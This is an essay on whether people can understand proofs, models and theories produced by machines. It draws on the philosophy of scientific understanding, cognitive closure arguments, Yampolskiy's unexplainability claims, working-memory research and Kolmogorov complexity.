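# Can Humans Understand Scientific Theories Made by Machines?

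## Knowing that a result is true and understanding why

Computer systems now produce proofs, equations, predictions, designs and game strategies that people can check and use before anyone can say why they work. Whether people can come to understand such results, and how, is a question partly for the philosophy of science and partly for the study of how people learn. The question is older than present-day artificial intelligence. In the summer of 1953, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used MANIAC, an early electronic computer at Los Alamos, to simulate a chain of masses joined by springs whose force was not quite proportional to their stretch. They expected the energy to end up evenly distributed along the chain. Instead, it spread out, came back, and spread out again. As the physicist Iulia Georgescu recounts in *Science Needs Scientists*, this puzzle later helped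 lead physicists to solitons (waves that keep their shape as they travel) and to chaos theory.

People can know when high tide will come without understanding why. A swimmer who looks up tomorrow's high tide in a tide table knows the time, and not by a lucky guess, because the people who compile the tables are reliable. Philosophers call this knowledge by testimony, because it rests on someone else's word. Her neighbour, who fishes, has noticed that high tide comes about fifty minutes later each day. He can predict next week's tides from today's without a table, but he cannot say why the rule works. A friend of theirs feels that he understands tides, because the Moon pulls up the water beneath it, until someone asks him why most coasts have two high tides a day. The reason is that the Moon pulls the near side of the Earth harder than the centre, and the centre harder than the far side, so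 the water bulges on both sides. Someone who has grasped this can also work out that tides should be larger when the Sun and Moon line up.

Understanding a result means being able to explain why it holds, predict what would change if conditions changed, and apply its ideas to new problems. A person can hold a true belief, accept testimony, make successful predictions or feel a sense of insight without understanding the result.

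The tide table covers one subject, while Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that covers every subject. It can provide a vaccine, a checkable proof or the structure of a protein, and it is always correct but never gives a reason. They think people should use its answers. But nobody in a world that relied on it could explain why the vaccine works, or continue the research if the oracle went away. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine a similar oracle that predicts the result of every particle-physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They say that, as scientists, they would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

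### De Regt's criterion, tried on a gas in a box

Carl Hempel, who did much to clarify what a scientific explanation is, did not think understanding deserved a theory, because he considered it a subjective, psychological by-product of scientific work. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) contrasts his view with that of the Dutch philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who wanted an account of understanding that fits what scientists actually do. De Regt developed this account in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). It holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and contains no contradiction.

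By de Regt's test, a theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing exact calculations.

The law that relates the pressure and volume of a gas is simple enough to try this on. The derivation in *Kinetic Theory of Gases* starts from a cube with edges of length L that holds N molecules, each of mass m and speed v, and supposes that a third of them fly back and forth along each axis. A molecule that hits a wall and bounces straight back changes its momentum by 2mv. It returns to the same wall after crossing the box twice, which takes a time 2L/v. So it exerts an average force of 2mv divided by 2L/v, or mv²/L. With N/3 molecules hitting that wall, the total force is Nmv²/3L. Pressure is force divided by area, the area is L², and L³ is the volume V, which gives

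PV = ⅓Nmv².

The kinetic energy of one gas molecule is ½mv², and temperature is a measure of the molecules' average kinetic energy. For a fixed amount of gas, pressure times volume is proportional to that average, so halving the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the pressure.

Someone who has followed this derivation can work out roughly how a gas will behave without doing the algebra, which passes de Regt's test. Pushing in a piston gives the molecules less far to travel, so they hit the walls more often and the pressure rises. Heating the gas makes them hit both harder and more often. A person who knows only the rule that pressure times volume is constant predicts just as well over the ordinary range, but she has no reason to expect the rule to fail when the gas is very dense. A person who understands the law does expect this, because the derivation assumes that the molecules take up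 negligible room and exert no forces on one another, simplifications that *Fundamental Assumptions* spells out and that don't hold in a very dense gas. She can also say how each effect changes the pressure. Molecules that fill space leave less of it to move in, which raises the pressure, while molecules that attract one another hold back those about to strike the wall, which lowers it. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also links de Regt's qualitative grasp to the ability to predict how a system would behave in circumstances that have not occurred.

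De Regt himself acknowledges that the test has limits. In *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) stress that passing it is sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility, and that it suits sciences with quantitative theories. They compared nine disciplines. Chemists can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly only for the tiniest molecules, so they reason instead with pictures of where electrons are likely to be and how those regions overlap. Neuroscientists have many models but few fundamental theories, so in their field the test has to apply to models. Engineers let software compute the stresses in a building and then reason from a coloured map of where they are high. The engineers' case matters for machine results in general because it shows that a person can hand over an enormous calculation and still understand what it means.

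On this view, intelligibility is a relation between a theory and its users that depends on their skills and background. Later scientists may easily understand a theory that baffled an earlier generation. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) state explicitly that which theories are intelligible can change over time. So if nobody can make sense of a machine's result today, that is weak evidence about whether anybody ever will.

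### Progress as growth in understanding

If understanding is more than knowledge, increasing it may also be the goal of science. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses when scientific knowledge accumulates. Finnur Dellsén (2016) disagrees in *Scientific Progress*, arguing that science progresses when scientists come to grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than before.

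The gas example also separates the two views, but only partly. Suppose a laboratory measures the pressure of air at ten thousand new volumes, all within the range where the law holds. Scientists would know ten thousand more facts, but they could already have predicted every one, so by Dellsén's standard they would have made almost no progress. The molecular derivation, by contrast, lets them explain the law and predict where it fails. A defender of Bird can reply that knowing why the law holds is also knowledge, and of a more valuable kind. Park (2017), in *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?*, argues that Dellsén's criticisms of Bird fail. He also raises an objection based on idealisation. Nobody believes that a third of the molecules in a box fly along each axis; physicists accept it for the purpose of the derivation. Park argues that if understanding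 requires only this sort of acceptance, growth in understanding cannot account for scientific progress.

The dispute is unsettled. Dellsén's formula says "explain *or* predict", so a machine-made rule that only predicts can already be progress, but scientists have to *grasp how* to predict. A physicist with the formula for a gas plainly does, but it is much less clear whether a physicist who types numbers into a trained model and reads off the answer does. In *The Noetic Approach*, Dellsén later restated the view so that progress happens when research enables relevant members of society to understand a phenomenon better. That version shifts attention from what scientists themselves grasp to what their publications enable others to understand, and an unexplained printout does rather little to help others understand.

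### Degrees of understanding, and who has it

Hubert and Malfatti (2023) observe in *Towards Ideal Understanding* that understanding comes in degrees. A pupil who can say that squeezed gas pushes back harder because its molecules hit the walls more often understands something, but a physicist who can also estimate when the gas law will fail understands more. Anyone who claims that "nobody understands" a result therefore usually needs to specify what degree of understanding they mean.

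Understanding can also belong to a group. Krenn and Champion mention that hundreds of researchers worked for two or three decades on the design of today's gravitational-wave detectors. Nobody expects one member of such a collaboration to master every part, but each part needs someone who can answer questions about it, and the answers need to fit together. Sometimes they don't fit. De Regt and colleagues describe how one group of earth scientists studied why a fork in a river stays open or closes, while another independently studied how rivers abandon their channels for new ones. Researchers recognised only early in this century that an unstable fork is an important part of how a river changes course, and the two groups still have no general common understanding of both processes.

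Heidari and Mohseni, following the philosopher Kenneth Boyd, warn that group understanding is empty if no member needs to grasp anything. A society with a full archive of correct results that no one could explain would then count as understanding them, which is absurd. Heidari and Mohseni therefore require that the understanding be distributed among people, that the community as a whole can check and contest it, and that members pass the ability on to newcomers.

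One objection is that scientists have always relied on trust, and that relying on a machine is no different from relying on a colleague in another department. Heidari and Mohseni answer that the colleague understands, and others can question her. When no human understands a machine's output, there is nobody in the community to ask. Their answer seems right about understanding, but it does not show that the output is unreliable, and they do not claim it does.

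### How to tell whether someone understands

Since the feeling of insight misleads, any serious test of understanding has to look at what people can do. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), including de Regt, start from this idea in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. They note that teachers use exams to assess what students understand, without looking inside their heads.

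The proposed Scientific Understanding Benchmark would test people and machines with questions at three levels. What-questions ask for information, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions ask for an explanation, often a contrastive one, such as why patient A recovered rather than patient B. What-if questions, the highest level, ask how things would have gone, or would go, under other conditions. For example, what happens to the period of a mass on a spring if the spring is stiffer, or if it breaks? The second case is harder for anyone who has merely memorised a formula, because a broken spring takes the system outside the model, while a stiffer one changes a quantity within it. Experts in each field would write and weight the questions, keep the answers off the internet, and pool their tests into the benchmark. The paper proposing it has no finished question set and no scores.

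Heidari and Mohseni put more weight on the ability to challenge a claim and reject it when it is wrong. A good way to test this is to plant a mistake, such as concluding from PV = ⅓Nmv² that, at the same temperature, a gas of heavier molecules must exert a higher pressure. A person who understands the law sees that heavier molecules move more slowly at a given temperature, by just enough to cancel the effect of their greater mass. To test whether the ideas carry over to a new problem, one could ask how light bouncing off a mirror would push on it, which requires the same counting of momentum.

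The four signs of understanding, then, are explaining, predicting under changed conditions, finding errors, and solving new problems. We can also use them to check whether teaching has worked. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues suggested that a machine understands a theory if it can teach it to a student so well that a referee cannot tell the student's explanations from the machine's. Barman and colleagues point out that a good teacher would fail this test with a poor student, that two equally wrong explanations would pass, and that the result depends heavily on the referee. They propose testing the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material, and measuring the gain.

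The scheme is harder to apply to results that nobody yet understands, because no expert can mark the answers to the why-questions. Barman and colleagues concede that some questions have no known answer, and suggest keeping them and scoring them once research has settled them. What-if questions are less of a problem, because an experiment or another run of the model can often show whether a person's prediction was right before anyone can explain why.

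### Verified results and understood results

A result is verified when somebody has checked that it is correct by an accepted method, such as a repeated experiment, a clinical trial or a formal proof check. It is understood when some people can also explain, defend, criticise and extend it. The distinction follows Heidari and Mohseni, who add that verification does not guarantee truth. Replication shows that a finding is robust, and a formal check shows that a statement follows, provided that the checker is sound and people translated the statement correctly.

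People have long known that some results are true without fully understanding why. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and they still lack one for lithium. The same gap exists in mathematics. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof starts with n = 1, where the rule holds, and shows that if it holds for the first n odd numbers, adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)², so the rule holds for every n. Another proof arranges n² dots in a square and adds an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots, which makes the next larger square. Both proofs establish the rule, but many people feel that only the second explains why it is true. As de Regt and colleagues put it, every proof shows that a theorem is true and explanatory proofs also show why, although philosophers still disagree about what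 makes a proof explanatory.

Computers can widen this gap because they can establish that a result is true without explaining why. A machine-generated theory, broadly defined, is anything a computer system produces that amounts to a claim about its subject, such as a proof, an equation fitted to data, a trained model that predicts the shape of a protein, a design for an instrument, or a strategy for a game. Many recent examples come from neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. No one writes these values by hand; a training procedure changes them bit by bit until the outputs fit a set of examples. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Together, a network that writes proofs and an assistant that checks them can produce a theorem that is certainly correct, given its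 formal statement, even if no person understands the proof. Heidari and Mohseni raise this possibility when discussing the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, many of them with proofs that Lean can check.

### Five reasons why a result may not be understood

A competent person may study a verified result and still not see why it holds. This can happen for at least five reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

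Readers may not understand why a result is true because the proof is badly explained. A proof can depend on one simple idea that is hard to find among the notation and confusingly ordered steps. A better writer can fix this without adding any mathematics.

An argument can also be too long to understand, even if each step is easy and well explained. If it has ten million steps, explaining each one more clearly does not help. The reader needs a shorter argument, and there may not be one.

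The user of a trained model can see its inputs and outputs, but the steps between them are arithmetic on numbers she can't interpret. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity. A company creates the same problem when it publishes a result but keeps the method secret. Georgescu sees another source of opacity in AI tools that combine hundreds of unlike sources at once, so that a scientist can no longer easily trace the path from evidence to conclusion.

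A reader may also fail to understand a result because she lacks a concept. Someone who doesn't know about molecules could read a short, complete table of gas pressures and still not understand why the pressures vary as they do. Similarly, a machine may sort its cases by a distinction that people have no word for yet. Someone then has to form the concept and teach it before others can understand the result.

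The last possibility is that the human mind cannot understand why the result is true. Krenn and Champion note that people look for simplified models because their memory and speed are limited, and that a system with different resources could develop models beyond human capacity. From the outside, this looks the same as the other four cases, because in all of them capable people try to understand and fail. Krenn and two physicists used algorithms to find more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than existing plans. Anyone with the training can compute how the designs perform, but after half a year of analysis the researchers still could not say what the underlying idea was. Their failure may reflect a limit of the mind, but a tangled design or a missing concept would explain it equally well, and half a year is too short to rule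 those out.

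## Whether some theories are beyond any human mind

Even decades of failure to understand a result cannot show that it is beyond human minds, because someone may later succeed. People who believe in such limits therefore argue from what minds are like, as do people who deny them.

### The rat and the prime numbers

Rats can learn complicated mazes for a reward. But the linguist Noam Chomsky says in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014) that no amount of training will get a rat through a maze based on prime numbers. In the version described in the blog post *Cognitive Capacity*, the rat must turn right at the second, third, fifth and seventh branches, and at every other prime-numbered branch up to the ninety-seventh. The rat can see every branch, but it has no concept that distinguishes the ones where it must turn right.

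Chomsky argues that every evolved mind has a biological endowment that makes some thoughts possible and rules out others, just as the genes that give people arms and legs keep them from growing wings. Nothing guarantees that a particular species can grasp every true theory of the world, so some may be closed to people, as prime numbers are closed to rats. Philosophers call this cognitive closure. Chomsky considers it a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology, and notes that a mystery is always a mystery *for* some species. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that people cannot match unaided.

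The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the first premise without appealing to evolution. He argued that any finite thinking system has a structure that limits what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think" (quoted in Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020, *The end of science?*). If he is right, computers also have limits on what they can represent, though not necessarily the same limits as people.

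For the second premise, Boudry and colleagues cite Steven Pinker, who points out that it would have been wasteful for natural selection to give our ancestors brains that could understand the whole universe, because they did not need such brains to have children. Other philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from evolution, that creatures whose survival depended on understanding the world must have found it intelligible. But their argument applies only to the parts of the world that mattered for survival, such as animals, weather and thrown stones. It gives no reason to expect people to be good at thinking about curved space.

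Both premises are plausible, but they support only the conclusion that some theories *may* be closed to us. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, complains that people often move from the claim that biology constrains science to the unwarranted conclusion that we are closed to parts of the world. A fixed set of abilities can have an unlimited range. Ten digits are enough to write any whole number, and Chomsky himself stresses that people use language to express new thoughts without end. But an unlimited range can still leave things out, as the infinite series of even numbers leaves out every odd one. So the human mind's fixed structure does not settle what we can understand. To settle that, someone would have to identify a theory we cannot understand and explain why.

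### McGinn's candidate

In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. He imagines a mind built as David Hume thought human minds were, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. Such a mind could not conceive of atoms, because it has never seen one. It could still notice that ice melts and wonder why, so a mind can recognise a problem without being able to solve it.

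McGinn's candidate for a closed theory is the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain is responsible, and considers how people could form a concept of it. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain. Looking at the brain shows them things arranged in space, and McGinn cannot see how any spatial property could account for an experience. The remaining option is inference, which physicists used to form the concept of molecules, imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. McGinn argues that concepts formed to explain observations of the brain will likewise stay too close to those observations to explain consciousness. He thinks that even far more intelligent descendants would not find the explanation if they formed their concepts as we do.

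McGinn's claim about inference is the weakest step in his argument. He grants that mathematical concepts seem to depend on neither perception nor introspection, and physicists routinely use such concepts to describe things that resemble nothing they have seen. The physicist David Deutsch, following Karl Popper, holds that scientific theories are bold conjectures, which evidence tests but does not produce (editor's introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, 2019). If Deutsch is right, what people have perceived does not determine which theories they can think of. McGinn could answer that no conjecture has yet removed the mystery of consciousness, but he concedes that a long history of failure is suggestive rather than conclusive.

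Daniel Dennett replies, in a passage Boudry and colleagues quote, that anyone who frames a question she claims nobody can answer has started the inquiry that might prove her wrong. Rats do not wonder about prime numbers the way people wonder about consciousness, and people who can state a problem can also look for evidence, try out partial answers and discover that they have stated it badly. This weakens the comparison with the rat, but it does not refute McGinn, whose Humean mind can also ask questions that it cannot answer.

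### Having a theory and finding it natural

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing being unable to produce the true theory of something with having the theory but being unable to grasp it intuitively. They say he claims the first, but his evidence is that the mind-body problem bewilders him, which bears only on the second. The charge fits the passages they quote from his 1993 book better than it fits his 1989 paper, where he also argues about how people form concepts. Still, the distinction is useful. Astronomers once had an excellent grasp of Ptolemy's false theory that the Sun goes round the Earth, and physicists may have true theories that will never feel natural to anyone.

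Boudry and colleagues illustrate the point with the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. They doubt that even mathematicians can picture one, but counting its edges is easy. Start with a square, which has four corners and four edges, and move it sideways to sweep out a cube. The square's first and last positions supply eight edges, and its four corners trace out four more, which makes twelve. A cube has eight corners, so moving it in a fourth direction gives 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges. Someone who follows this can explain why a tesseract has 32 edges, and can use the same method to work out that its five-dimensional equivalent has 32 + 32 + 16 = 80. She therefore understands the result, even though she cannot picture a tesseract.

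Quantum mechanics is a harder case. Boudry and colleagues point out that beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, but experts often know what sort of result to expect before they do the detailed calculation. That is very close to de Regt's test for an intelligible theory, even though Richard Feynman said he could safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics. The experts lack a picture drawn from everyday life, but de Regt's test doesn't require one.

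Chomsky draws a gloomier lesson from the history of physics. From Galileo to Newton, he says, people called a theory intelligible only if it described a mechanism whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself called an absurdity. Later physicists got used to it, and in Chomsky's view they lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories about it. De Regt and Dieks can describe the same history as a change in what physicists found intelligible. The two accounts differ on whether contact between parts was ever the right standard. If understanding is judged by what people can explain and predict, Newton's successors understood a great deal about gravity, including why tides are larger when the Sun and Moon line up.

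### Tools and colleagues

Boudry and colleagues also object that Chomsky and McGinn consider only a single brain working without help. Instruments can turn ultraviolet light, which nobody can see, into something visible, and scientists use mathematics and computers to model the climate, which nobody can do in her head. Many people working together can also understand what none of them could understand alone.

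Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reasoned that humans had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects and so would never understand curved space or quantum states. Human biology has changed little since then, yet people now have theories of both. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls a problem closed to human minds should show that no combination of aids, including aids not yet invented, would bring people closer to solving it. If there is a limit, they expect scientific progress to become gradually harder as people approach it, rather than stop suddenly.

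The historical evidence against a limit on human understanding is weaker than it looks, because it includes only the difficult theories that people eventually reached. The record would look much the same if there were others that nobody has ever managed to think of. Placing the burden of proof on those who claim there is a limit does not show that there is none either, and Boudry and colleagues accept that they cannot rule one out.

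Some aids do not improve understanding. Someone with a written list of the right turns could get through the prime-number maze without having heard of prime numbers. An ultraviolet detector, by contrast, gives a scientist something to reason about. Whether an artificial intelligence extends human understanding depends on which of these it resembles. If it only supplies answers, people may be able to do more without being able to explain more. If people can use it to explain results and predict new cases themselves, relying on it is no more suspect than relying on pencil and paper.

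### Deutsch's argument from universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that nothing is beyond human understanding and calls people "universal explainers". According to Physics Today's review, the book's theme is the unlimited problem-solving ability of reason that seeks explanations.

Deutsch's argument starts from the idea that a mind is a program. He said on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, that there is nothing to him except the program running in his brain. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one simple machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, can carry out any computation that any other machine of this kind can, given enough time and tape. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same by following the machine's rules. If the minds of aliens and artificial intelligences are also programs, a person could in principle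 compute anything they can. Deutsch argues that their only advantages are speed and memory, and that people can get more of both from computers.

Someone could dispute that minds are programs, or that Turing's machine could reproduce every physical process, but the argument has a gap even if both claims are true. A woman who worked through, on paper, every multiplication in a trained neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins would get the right shape but have no idea why it was right. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters, without understanding a word. If the woman simulated the whole mind of an alien physicist, something on her desk might understand the alien's theory, but it would not follow that she understood it.

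Deutsch distinguishes explaining from computing. A contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that he would hardly need a separate idea of a universal explainer if being a universal computer were enough. His defenders can say that people also create explanations, and that a person who learned the alien's theory would be changing her own program rather than simulating someone else's. But this defense requires a brain that can take on any idea. Another contributor objects that people cannot wipe and reload their brains, and so may be stuck with some built-in structure, such as the innate grammar that Chomsky describes. Turing's result does not resolve this dispute, because it establishes which computations a person can carry out, not which ideas her brain can take on.

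Deutsch also argues that if we could not understand something about the world, however much speed and memory we had, it would be inexplicable, and believing in it would amount to believing in the supernatural. McGinn's paper contains a good answer. Light outside the visible spectrum is just as real and natural as light that people can see. Similarly, a theory that no human could grasp might be inexplicable only to us, and an ordinary scientific theory to some other mind.

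### What a lifetime allows

Even when following a computation would be enough for understanding, a person may not have time to finish it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the time and memory a computation needs matter to philosophy, as well as whether something is computable at all.

Suppose the only way to answer some question is to try every setting of a row of on-off switches. Each extra switch doubles the work. A person who tries one setting a second for eighty years gets through about 2.5 billion, enough for 31 switches. A machine that tries a billion settings a second can manage 61 switches in the same time, but 100 switches would take it about 40 trillion years. So some questions that can be answered in principle are out of reach for both people and machines. But only the machine can finish a huge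 range of other work, because it does in a day what would take the person about 2.7 million years.

Deutsch replies that people should let the computer do it, just as they have long used paper. This works well for calculation, but it works for understanding only if a person needs to follow much less than the machine had to compute. That is often the case. In the switch example, finding a setting that works may take billions of attempts, but checking it takes one. In a 2013 essay for Slate, the writer Samuel Arbesman imagines one paper showing that A implies B and another showing that B implies C, buried in a literature too large for anyone to read. A program that combines them discovers that A implies C, which people would probably have missed but anyone can understand at once. So the length of a machine's search does not by itself tell us how hard the result is to understand.

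### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks advanced AI will make decisions that people can never fully understand. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes two claims. *Unexplainability* means that for some decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* means that for some decisions, no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

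He imagines a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. An explanation of a refusal that gives only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that also contributed, while one that includes every fact and every weight in the network is just a copy of the network.

Yampolskiy generalises this by treating the explanation of a decision as compression without loss of information. No such method can shorten every message. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least two of the eight would have to share a shorter version. This theorem does not show that a useful AI system's decisions are among the messages that cannot be shortened. Systems that work because the world has regularities may well make many decisions that can be stated briefly.

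Yampolskiy's demand for complete accuracy matters even more. By that standard, the molecular derivation of the gas law is not an accurate explanation of the pressure in a real box of air, because it simplifies the molecules and leaves out their individual positions. Yet people who can follow it understand the law. An explanation can leave out almost everything and still be good if what it leaves out makes little difference to the question. Whether two facts are enough to explain the mortgage decision depends on whether the other 98 would have changed it. Yampolskiy says they could have, and sometimes they would, but this has to be checked case by case and can't be settled by his general argument.

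He also appeals to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argues that if AI decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, some decisions must have no explanation. Yampolskiy only assumes this correspondence, and he concedes that it need not preserve what the decisions mean. Gödel's theorem also applies to machines. If a statement has no proof in some system, neither an AI nor a person can find one there, so the theorem does not show a difference between what they can prove.

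He also argues that a human mind has finitely many possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind with many more. This would follow if understanding something required a separate mental state for each of its states. But people understand why the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n, though nobody could think about each of the infinitely many values of n. They can do this because one idea covers all the cases. Nobody knows whether such ideas exist for the workings of a very large AI system, and we can't find out by counting states.

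Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use a counting argument in *Xeno-Interpretability* to show that some possible properties of an idealised network's internal states have no finite description. All finite descriptions could in principle be put in a numbered list, but there are too many possible properties for any such list. The argument applies equally to descriptions written by machines and by people. It does not show that any real network uses these indescribable properties, and Pierucci and colleagues call that an empirical question.

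Yampolskiy's remaining argument is that students need more ability for harder subjects, so a concept that required an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, because nobody has ever scored so high. It is plausible that some ideas are too hard for anyone, but IQ is a poor way to show it. An IQ score gives a person's standing relative to other people. On the usual scale, 250 would be ten standard deviations above average, too rare to expect even once among everyone who has ever lived. Nobody knows how to determine what IQ a theory requires, either. The argument also leaves out collaboration and tools. Yampolskiy acknowledges that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it, so people might still understand many things that only a machine could have discovered.

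He also compares people with simple machines that provably cannot do what more powerful ones can. A machine with a fixed, finite memory cannot check whether brackets match when they may be nested to any depth, because it can only count up to a fixed limit. But he concedes that people, given infinite time, belong to the same class as the superintelligent systems he has in mind, and would fall short only in practice. He and Deutsch agree on this but differ over how much it matters that nobody has infinite time.

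### Beyond us in principle, in practice, or without help

Some theories may be beyond any human mind, however much time and help we have, but nobody has proved this. Chomsky and Fodor give good reasons to take the claim seriously, and Deutsch's argument does not rule it out. But McGinn's attempt to identify such a theory depends on a doubtful account of how people form concepts, and none of Yampolskiy's theorems applies to human understanding without an extra assumption that he does not prove. The claim would also be hard to confirm, because a theory we could never understand looks just like one that nobody has explained well yet.

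Some theories are certainly beyond an unaided person. Nobody could have worked out general relativity without writing and other people's mathematics. This limit has moved many times, and it gives little reason for pessimism as long as the people who use such aids can still explain what they have found.

For machine results, the most important version of this claim is the practical one, that some theories may take more time or attention than anyone has, even with help. This is already true of some calculations. Whether it is true of explanations depends on whether a long calculation has a short reason behind it, and neither Deutsch's argument nor Yampolskiy's can establish whether a particular result has one.

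## Length, compression and the effect of new concepts

A port with two high tides a day has about 700 of them in a year. Nobody can keep 700 times and heights in mind while reasoning, but anyone can remember the fisherman's fifty-minute rule. For a person to hold a theory in mind, the theory has to be compressed, which means stating a body of facts or steps in a much shorter form from which someone can recover them by reasoning.

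The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who described the electrical pulse of a nerve cell with four variables and a few parameters. Sodium rushes into the cell, potassium flows out more slowly, and together they produce the pulse. People can run a theory this short in their heads, which they must do to answer what-if questions without a computer.

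Being short does not make a theory understandable, though. A computer can compress a text file to half its size, but people can't read the result. A compressed description helps someone understand only if they can work with its terms.

### How much a person can hold in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can keep about seven items in immediate memory, and most adults can repeat a list of about seven random digits. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, drew on many kinds of experiment and put the limit at three to five items. Miller did not object, and Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, quotes an email in which Miller recalled that he already suspected in 1954 that people reached seven by combining the beginning of the list, which they had rehearsed, with an echo of its end.

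To understand something, a person usually also has to see how the items affect one another. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) tested how many interacting variables people can handle. They showed bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics to 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all of whom had experience of reading such data. Each graph came with an incomplete written description, which the participants had to complete correctly. One topic was cakes. Suppose people prefer fresh cake to frozen, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. Then the effect of freshness depends on flavour, which is a two-way interaction. If that dependence changes when the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way, and so on.

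Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction took eight bars and a four-way interaction took sixteen. Interactions with more variables might therefore have been harder only because there were more bars to look at. To rule this out, Halford and colleagues compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, which also takes eight bars, and one four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

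The University of Queensland (2005) announced that most humans cannot represent relations between more than four variables. The finding rests on thirty people and one kind of task, which is weak evidence for a universal human limit, but the participants were practised at reading graphs, so there is little reason to expect other people to do better. The limit applies only when a person has to consider all the variables together. Many problems with more variables are easy because people can consider them one at a time.

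Psychologists disagree about what limits working memory. Some think it has a fixed number of slots, others that it spreads a limited resource over all the items, sometimes too thinly to be useful. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that the limit is on the temporary links between items and their places. In his experiments, people who got a word wrong mostly gave another word from the same list, and very rarely one that was not on it. They remembered the words but had lost track of which belonged where. A reader halfway through a long proof can likewise remember all the symbols but forget what each one stands for.

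### Chunking

Miller told Cowan that he had cared less about the size of the limit than about how people get round it. They do so by chunking, or treating several items as one familiar unit. The nine letters FBICIAUSA are hard to remember individually, but anyone who knows the FBI, the CIA and the USA has only three things to remember.

Physicists do the same with the gas law. PV = ⅓Nmv² contains five quantities, one more than the limit that Halford and colleagues found. But ½mv² is the kinetic energy of a molecule, so a physicist can treat mass and speed as a single quantity and read the law as PV = ⅔N times that energy. For a fixed amount of gas, this leaves pressure, volume and energy, and she can think of the energy as temperature.

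Units can contain other units, so a limit of about four does not stop people from reasoning about things with thousands of parts. But they have to learn the units first, and someone who has never heard of the CIA sees three letters. Good units may also be hard to find. Yampolskiy's imagined mortgage network used a hundred facts about an applicant. A loan officer could go through them one by one if each added or subtracted points independently, but if the effect of each depended on a dozen others, she would need a new unit that summarised the dozen, and there might not be one.

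### The shortest possible description

Kolmogorov complexity is an exact measure of how short a description can be. For a string of binary digits, it is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. Andrei Kolmogorov and two others arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s. Changing the programming language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for another.

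A very short program can print a string of a million alternating zeros and ones. A very short program can also print the first million binary digits of π, although they look patternless to anyone who does not recognise them. For a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results that can print it.

The count that showed that some three-digit strings cannot be shortened also shows how rare large savings are. To shorten one of the 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits by more than 10 bits, someone needs a program of at most n − 11 bits. Counting the empty program, the number of programs that short is

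1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.

There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 1,024 (2¹⁰) of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits can be compressed by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20.

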